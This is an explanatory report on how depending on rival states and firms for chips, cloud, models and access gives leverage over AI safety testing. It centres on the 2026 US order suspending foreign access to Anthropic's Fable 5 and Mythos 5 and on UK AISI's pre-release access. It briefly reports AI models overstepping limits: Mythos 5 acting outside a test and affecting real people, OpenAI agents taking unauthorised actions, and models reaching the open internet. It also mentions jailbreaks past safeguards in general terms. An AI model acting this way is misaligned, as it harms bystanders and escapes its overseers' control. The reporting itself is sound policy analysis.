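# Relying on rival states and firms for AI safety infrastructure

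## What AI safety infrastructure is and how dependence on it gives leverage

AI safety infrastructure consists of the chips, computing power, models, testing tools, data and access rights needed to test, monitor or restrain AI systems. Governments, universities and AI companies all do this work, but few own everything they use for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable models of their time), depends on American companies for most of the systems it examines. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested Chinese models as well as American ones. Even Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

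Anyone who cannot quickly replace such an input depends on the supplier who controls it. This is ordinary commerce until the two become rivals, either as competing companies or as states that distrust each other. The supplier can then use the input to get something else it wants.

| Layer | What safety work needs it for | Who controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running the models under test | Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips; TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan |
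| Cloud | Renting compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and test AI models | Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, lead the market |
| Models | Serving as the object of a test, and often as a tool that writes or grades one | American companies hold the leading closed models; Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run |
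| Testing tools and data | Running tests, and comparing results with real misuse | AISI gives away its Inspect software; AI labs and private vendors hold much of the rest |
| Access rights | Permission to test, above all pre-release access, which comes before customers have the model | The developer grants it, and the developer's government can forbid it |

The layers differ in how much leverage they give. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain or network whose controller can deny others access, and Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, warns against using the word for every shortage. A shortage of skilled workers may slow an industry and raise its costs, but usually no one can cut off the supply at a single point. Wood counts Taiwan's advanced chip production and the cloud platforms as chokepoints. AISI's Inspect is not one by this definition, because anyone who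 has a copy can keep using it after a dispute. Pre-release access to a company's model is at the other extreme, because only that company can grant it. A tester who loses access can only wait for the public release, by which time the test is much less useful.

### What a supplier can do

The simplest form of leverage is the power to cut off supply. A cloud company can close an account, and a lab can end a tester's access. A government can force either to do so with an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Examples of export controls include the American order of June 2026 that affected foreign safety testers and China's controls on rare earths. When supply is cut off, the dependent party can at least see what it has lost and start looking for a replacement the same day.

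A supplier can use observation to learn about those who depend on it while the input keeps working. A company that hosts a model can normally read the prompts a tester sends, and so learn which dangers worry the tester and which jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) succeed. A cloud company can see roughly how much compute a rival lab rents and when its use jumps. For chips, observation could mean location verification, a technical check of where a chip is physically operating.

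A supplier can also secretly alter the input. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, lists "supply chain attacks" beside sanctions and export measures as current weapons. The best-known older case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines, which more than a hundred governments used to protect their messages. A comparable trick would be hard to catch in a hosted AI model, because the supplier could send testers a more cautious version than the one customers get. An open-weight model gives better protection because testers can check that their file matches everyone else's, although this would not reveal behaviour the developer had trained in from the start.

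Dependence can give a supplier leverage even if the supplier does nothing, because a tester or regulator who wants to be invited back may soften a finding, choose an easier test or delay publication. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a similar problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot isolate the effect of the auditors' dependence on the plants. The auditors' incentive was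 also a fee, whereas an AI tester's would be access. The result is still worrying for AI, because few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

### Theories of unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how dependence on trade gives a state leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe as his main example. Trade can strengthen a state by bringing in goods that are useful in war, which Hirschman called the supply effect, or by making other states depend on it, which he called the influence effect. Eichengreen (2026), in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, summarizes the influence effect as a dominant state arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted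 for less than 2% of Germany's trade, so Germany could stop the trade without much harm to itself and Bulgaria could not.

Hirschman argued that a trading partner is more dependent the more it gains from the trade and the longer and harder it would be to adjust if the trade stopped. He added that businesses that depend on the trade will press their own government to stay on good terms with the supplier's government, so the supplier doesn't need to threaten anyone. A tester who softens a report is under much the same pressure.

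In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his book's account as too static because it stopped at the imbalance. A large state has many partners and gives each little attention, while a small partner thinks constantly about its dependence and works hard to escape it, and its efforts may end the unequal relation.

The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made the time needed for adjustment central to *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before anyone has changed policy, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after the affected party has done what it can. Suppose that two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is far more vulnerable, and that vulnerability gives its suppliers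 lasting power. Market share is therefore a poor guide to leverage over AI safety infrastructure. A lab that rents nine tenths of its compute from a rival but can move within weeks may be less vulnerable than a regulator that relies on a single data feed nobody else can supply.

Both of these accounts deal mainly with pairs of states. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the argument to networks. Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its control over a central point, or hub, in a network to coerce or spy on others. They explain that hubs form without anyone planning them for this purpose. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and the best-connected members learn fastest. Once a hub exists, anyone who leaves it alone is at a large disadvantage,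 so a challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move together.

Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a competing system owned by a single New York bank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Banks had built it to save money, and governments later found that they could use it to see who was paying whom and to shut out a country's banks.

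Farrell and Newman call the power to observe the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else, and the power to deny the "chokepoint effect". The article has no equivalent term for secret alteration. To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. The second requirement is often the limiting one. In financial messaging, the United States could both watch other states and cut them off if its allies agreed. On the internet, it could watch without their consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. So the leverage a cloud company gives its government depends on what that government may lawfully order it to do, as well as on where the company has its headquarters.

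Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the idea more broadly, as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That would include companies, while Farrell and Newman write about states. Keeping their term for states is practical because companies' leverage may be easier to limit. A cloud company that could switch off a rival lab's servers has the same kind of leverage, but it rests on a contract, and a court or competition authority may be able to restrict it.

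Their 2019 article held that very few powers could do this, mainly the United States, with the European Union and increasingly China behind it. By 2025 they thought the American lead had shrunk. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), Farrell's newsletter piece about their Foreign Affairs article, gives as its chief evidence that Washington eased its own threats that June to keep China from withholding rare earths. Farrell also describes how some American officials had justified earlier limits on chip sales to China. They believed that AI was close to a point that would bring large military and economic advantages. On Farrell's reading, they could accept losing leverage over China later if the United States reached that point first. Their reasoning implies that using any chokepoint gives the other side a reason to build around it.

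### When mutual dependence restrains conflict

Two sides are mutually dependent when each controls something the other cannot quickly replace. A long liberal tradition in international relations regards this as a restraint, because war or a trade cut-off would destroy an exchange that both sides value. Nye later applied the idea to cyberattacks, arguing that states whose systems are entangled have less reason to launch attacks that would also damage themselves. Keohane and Nye doubted that networks would stay centred on the United States and expected other members to form more links with each other over time, whereas Farrell and Newman think that the important networks have become more centralised. They disagree about how quickly alternatives appear, and for AI inputs that could well vary from one layer to the next.

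Realists, who start from states' fear for their security, draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that dependence makes a state vulnerable, and that the state may try to escape it by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Considerable evidence supports each view, as Snyder notes in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), a review of Dale Copeland's attempt to settle the debate, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015).

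Copeland argues that dependence promotes peace while leaders expect trade to continue, but pushes them towards war once they expect to lose it. Current trade matters less than expected future trade. A state that expects to be cut off also foresees the cost of rebuilding its economy without the lost goods, and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland discusses the case of Japan in 1941. The United States had stopped selling Japan oil. Japanese diplomats tried three rounds of talks to restore the trade, and the government moved definitely towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. Copeland adds that a third country made a deal impossible. Roosevelt kept the sanctions because Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union,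 which was then fighting Hitler.

Copeland surveyed 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for the condition in 86.7% of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham, the harshest critic in the roundtable, objected that the sample contains only periods that ended in a crisis or war. It therefore leaves out quiet relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, where the peaceful effect of trade would show. Fordham also thought some of the case histories were too brief to support their conclusions. Copeland answered a related doubt by saying that researchers have to rely on documents because nobody can survey dead leaders about what they expected. Monteiro and Debs (2018) also object, in *An Economic Theory of War*, that the theory does not tie expectations to objective features of the international system, which makes it hard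 to predict when they will change.

They also record an older argument that trade may have no clear net effect on war. If one side would lose a great deal by fighting, its enemy may feel freer to escalate, so trade restrains both sides only if both would be hurt by comparable amounts. These objections weaken Copeland's percentage more than his general idea. An announced plan to replace a supplier, or to stop serving a customer, can change behaviour long before deliveries stop.

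### How often economic coercion succeeds

Research on economic sanctions is the closest thing to a statistical record of such leverage. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, which would make the success rate about 4%. Of the other 35, Pape concluded that military force had decided 18, eight showed no real concession, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were too unclear to judge.

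Most of that gap comes from different definitions of success. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each case out of four for how far the target gave way and again for how far sanctions had contributed, multiplied the two scores, and counted nine or more as a success. A partial concession could therefore count even if other pressure had also contributed. Pape counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. Elliott replied in 1998 that governments seldom use sanctions alone, so counting only cases where nothing else was at work misses much of the effect of sanctions.

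The size of the demand matters too. Hufbauer and colleagues found in the 2007 edition of their book that sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time, compared with roughly 30% for attempts to change a regime or a major policy. Counts of imposed sanctions also miss many successes, because a target that expects to lose will often concede at the threat, as Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Imposed sanctions are therefore disproportionately those whose threat had already failed.

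Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is the most relevant to rivals. Drezner argues that governments are quicker to sanction adversaries than allies, but that adversaries concede less because they expect further disputes and fear that conceding now will weaken them in the next one. None of this research covers AI inputs, and as Farrell and Newman point out, most of it concerns states that close their own markets to a target, and little of it concerns control over a network. It gives reason to doubt that a supplier will usually get a large concession from a rival that depends on it heavily, but much less reason to doubt that the supplier will get small concessions in private.

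### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a testing body rents all its compute from one supplier. The numbers here are invented, in arbitrary units of cost. Losing the compute would cost the testing body 10 a month, and it would need 12 months to arrange a replacement. The supplier would lose 2 a month in income and would also need 12 months to find other customers.

The buyer would therefore lose 10 × 12 = 120 from the cut-off, and the supplier would lose 2 × 12 = 24. A buyer who is certain that the supplier would carry out the threat will yield to any demand if it would lose less than 120 by yielding. If the supplier wants the buyer to withhold an embarrassing finding, and the buyer would lose 50 by doing so, the buyer gives in. The supplier loses nothing, and an outsider sees no cut-off and probably no threat.

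This assumes the buyer is certain of being cut off, which is a strong assumption. Once the buyer has refused, the supplier must spend 24 to carry out the cut-off, which makes sense only if the buyer may still give in or other customers are watching. A buyer who thinks there is a one-half chance of a cut-off expects to lose 60 by refusing, so it will refuse any demand above 60. Drezner's point about rivals also fits these numbers. If yielding to a demand of 50 would invite two more like it, the buyer would lose 150 in total by yielding, so it does better to refuse and lose 120.

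If a second supplier could take over within two months, and nothing else about the compute changed, the buyer's loss would fall to 10 × 2 = 20. The buyer would then refuse the demand of 50 that it accepted before. The first supplier would still need a year to replace the lost income, so its loss would stay at 24, slightly more than the buyer's.

The buyer could also hold something that the supplier needs. Suppose the buyer's test results are worth 8 a month to the supplier, which would need 12 months to get them elsewhere. If each side responded to a cut-off with its own, the supplier would lose 24 + 96 = 120, as much as the buyer with its single source of compute, so neither has much reason to start. But if the supplier is training its own testing team, it will no longer stand to lose the 96 once that team is ready, and the old imbalance of 120 to 24 will return. A buyer that expects this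 has a reason to press its demands before then, which is Copeland's condition on a small scale.

These figures all concern the risk that a supplier will deny access. Adding a second supplier does not undo the first one's access to prompts it has already read, although running the same test through both might reveal that one of them had altered a model.

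## Foreign safety testers and access to American models, June to October 2026

AISI can get an unreleased model only from the company that developed it. Britain set up the institute in 2023, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that it assessed 30 models over the next two years. For early access, AISI depends heavily on two San Francisco companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), and both provide it voluntarily.

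In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from two new Claude models for 18 days. In September both companies released models that AISI had not tested first, and in October the British government announced that its early access would continue.

### Why AISI wants models before release

Before a model is released, its developer can still retrain it, strengthen its safeguards or postpone the launch. After the launch, a tester who finds a flaw can only report it, and some customers may already have found it.

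SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact example. On 26 October OpenAI gave SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, several versions of its next model. Some had no working classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. SecureBio wanted to know whether the model itself would refuse such requests if the classifiers failed. An early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would probably have protected the public anyway. But OpenAI had time to fix the model's own refusals because an outside group had the model three weeks early.

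Testers also need versions of models that customers never get. Hurel and colleagues rank access from black-box, where the tester sees only the model's answers, to white-box, where the tester can also inspect its trained parameters, architecture and training data. AISI has run hacking tests with a model's cyber safeguards turned off, to measure how much the model could help an attacker who had bypassed them. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

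AISI's tests have also revealed behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which a later model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

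A testing body that lost this kind of access could not make up for it by waiting for a model's release. AISI can buy the public version once a model is on sale, but Mythos and versions without safeguards never go on general sale.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first released Mythos in April to Project Glasswing, a small group of companies and agencies that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June it released a newer model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and to the general public as Fable 5, with much stronger ones. In the weeks before, AISI helped look for ways around Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records. The US government, private testers and Anthropic's own teams also took part, and together they all spent thousands of hours on the work.

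Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

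At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered it to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because American law recognises "deemed exports". The Export Administration Regulations, which govern technology with both civil and military uses, treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. So if a company shows a controlled file to a British engineer in San Francisco, it has exported the file to Britain. The regulations normally exempt permanent residents and refugees, but Lutnick's phrase "any foreign national" has no such exemption on its face.

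A deemed export can also happen without anyone noticing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company's sales software might automatically pass a foreign employee's question to Fable. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also went further than the usual idea of an export, because Fable users receive answers, not the model itself. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export.

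Anthropic cut off Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship, and when a request arrives through another company's software, Anthropic may not know who typed it. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

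Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over a hub before it can use it, and the government's choice of law here illustrates this. No statute let the government recall a model it thought unsafe. In an executive order of 2 June, it had only asked companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, a period that lobbying had reportedly cut from 90 days. It could already use export law, which restricts access by nationality.

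### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials believed that the bypass opened up parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as such a threat because none exceeded the standard Mythos had set. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, saying the company had dismissed the report as an isolated problem and could have avoided the order by fixing or pausing the model.

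This worry is reasonable. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards prevent ordinary Fable customers from using those skills. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of these skills. An official who learns of one bypass two or three days after a launch cannot know how many more there are.

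Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described their evidence only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same ones when Anthropic tested them. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

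Anthropic also objected to the precedent of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that this standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but they still weaken the case for a ban on foreigners. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping foreigners away from Fable denied them very little. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, so the people newly excluded were mainly those in friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States. The government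 had a better case for pausing Fable than for deciding by nationality who could use it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. All of them were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Lutnick's letter to the company, quoted in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, said the talks had brought "significant progress". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic continued to discuss with officials which foreign partners could have Mythos.

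The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

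Anthropic published four commitments to the American government. It would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and share its threat intelligence before publishing it. It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. It would also help write a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

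Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs and how easily others could find the technique. The June bypass would score low on the first two if Anthropic's account of it is right. An agreed scale might have settled much of the dispute in a day, but none existed at the time, and the government had published no threshold for acting.

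A government that cared about safety would want most of these things, and Anthropic had been working with American officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But all the promises of early access are to the American government, and none of the four mentions AISI.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models again, could hinder the sale. It was also in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. One person told Axios that the order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. OpenAI's next release is consistent with this, as the company initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's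 request.

### What foreign testers lost in June

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence and security institute RUSI, distinguishes three groups that seek access to frontier models: governments that want to inspect the models, independent evaluators, and security specialists who use the models to defend their own systems. A ban by nationality affected all three groups.

Many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, according to Axios. The order could stop foreign employees on safety teams from using the system they were supposed to study.

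AISI had helped to test Fable's original safeguards. While the order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully give AISI's foreign staff the model to check the replacement safeguards, whereas CAISI's American researchers could test both versions. This left fewer people looking for weaknesses when the government was most worried about them. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes does not prepare the United States for an AI-related crisis and weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in one. The interruption was short, however, and AISI was publishing results on Mythos 5 by early August.

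The European Union waited longer. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked that access days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The order lasted only 18 days, so it cannot by itself explain a delay of about three months. The talks had been slow before it and seem to have been slow afterwards.

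### The autumn releases

After the June order ended, AISI's access varied from one release to the next.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Very probably |
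| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | AISI tested it, but perhaps only after release |

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had withheld from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it issued with the model, cites outside testing by METR, an American research group. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision to withhold the model from AISI. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside AISI, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

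In the same week, by contrast, OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

On 22 September both companies released new models without giving them to AISI first. Politico reported two days later that they did so because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked them to hold the models back from British testers until American officials had examined them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

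If that was already the policy, it is strange that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier. Perhaps the policy concerned only who tested first, and the Americans had finished early enough for AISI to test the model too. But the second tester can easily miss its chance. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before launch. If the Americans and AISI each needed about that long, in turn, a developer would have to hold back a nearly finished model for more than six weeks. Few companies in a close race would do that for a foreign institute that could not require it.

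On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the American policy and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States, and credited a recent summit associated with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

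Britain needed six weeks, a minister's lobbying and perhaps a summit to recover access that AISI had previously received routinely. AISI could not regain that access by itself. It could not build the missing models, and it could not have learned what Mythos 5.1 could do by testing another company's model.

The November releases were an early test of the announcement. Anthropic launched its two new models on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz reviewed their system card, including a section on testing by AISI, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI could hardly have run its tests, written them up and sent them to Anthropic in two days, so it very probably had the model before launch.

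The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is less clear. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the launch, but the publication date does not show when the work began. Both models broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI cooperated closely. AISI reported no results for Claude models on this network, and wrote that it expected to test other labs' models in future.

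### Security, protectionism or a weak arrangement

American officials have an ordinary security interest in examining a powerful hacking tool before any foreign government does, even a close ally. Every extra tester is also another place from which a model could leak. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk in giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, compromised credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Google supported their project. They studied private testers rather than government ones, but a government tester's credentials can also be stolen.

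An AISI test in which Mythos 5 affected real people gives this argument some support. But the problem is not limited to AISI. The Next Web reports that Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

The security argument does not explain why AISI had to wait, since American and British officials could have tested the models at the same time. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and believes that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If Brundage is right, the United States lost useful information about its own companies' models by making AISI wait.

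According to the Financial Times, British officials suspected protectionism and feared that American AI companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected this to continue and wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that perspective, a group of foreign institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

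Protectionism fits the decision to readmit only American organisations on 26 June and the rule that Americans test first, but it fits the original order badly. Protectionism normally helps domestic companies against foreign ones, and this order took an American company's best product away from its customers while its foreign competitors went on selling theirs. RUSI's term "securitisation", which means presenting an issue as so grave a threat that a small circle can decide it outside ordinary politics, describes June better. The executive order of 2 June works in a similar way, because the threshold that decides which models it covers is classified, so companies and foreign testers cannot check whether officials are applying it consistently.

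There is little evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September to punish AISI for its report on Mythos 5, although the timing could suggest it. AISI had published the report on 4 August, four weeks earlier. A punishment of this kind would press testers to soften their findings. But AISI also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions in August, and OpenAI still gave AISI its next major model. In October Anthropic published its own detailed assessment of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to bury the incident.

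Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary arrangement. He wrote that an institute that relies on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. His explanation is the best supported because it holds whatever the motives were. AISI would have been unable to object whether Anthropic was responding to a request, protecting a sensitive model or trying to please the administration.

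A voluntary arrangement also lets others attach conditions unrelated to safety. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. Byrne was not speaking for the government, and there is no sign that Britain made any such concession in October. But British ministers now know they may have to ask for access again, which could make them more careful in unrelated disputes with Washington.

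The voluntary arrangement has survived. One company kept sharing in early September, and both appear to have been working with AISI again by the end of November. But AISI cannot plan around access it might lose before any given launch.

### What a legal right to test would change

The European Union has given itself such a right. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over information and documents. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so and require access to it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified American threshold.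 It is unclear whether the AI Office has used Article 92 to demand access to a frontier model. ENISA, a separate EU body, negotiated its access to Mythos 5.

The EU's leverage comes from its market. A company that wants European customers has something to lose by refusing, so each side depends on the other. This leverage is weakest when a model is not on sale in Europe. The Act covers models that a developer places on the European market. If a developer offered a model only to selected American organisations, it could argue that the Act did not apply, and the Commission would have no sales to restrict. Testing before release raises a similar difficulty, because the developer has not yet placed the model on any market.

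European law would not have overridden the order of 12 June either. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable for foreign testers that week, Anthropic could not have complied without breaking the American order. Because its headquarters are in California, it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government and argued with the EU afterwards.

A right to demand access can also make developers more guarded. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term, so a company could comply by giving very little. AISI cannot fine anyone, which may be one reason developers have let it test models without their safeguards. A regulator could demand the same access, but it would be harder to compel a company's engineers to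 be helpful.

A legal duty to give British testers access would have been most useful in September, when the obstacle was a company's own choice or an informal request from the White House. A developer could have cited that duty when officials asked it to wait. Britain has no such law, and the sovereign frontier model that a group of British companies plans to build would not give AISI a right to test American models.

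## Anthropic's rented computing and the rivals that supply it

Anthropic decides which outsiders may test its models, but it rents the computers that run those models. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the AI lab xAI that February. All four compete with Anthropic in AI, and Anthropic uses their computers both for safety work and to serve customers.

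### How Anthropic came to rent from competitors

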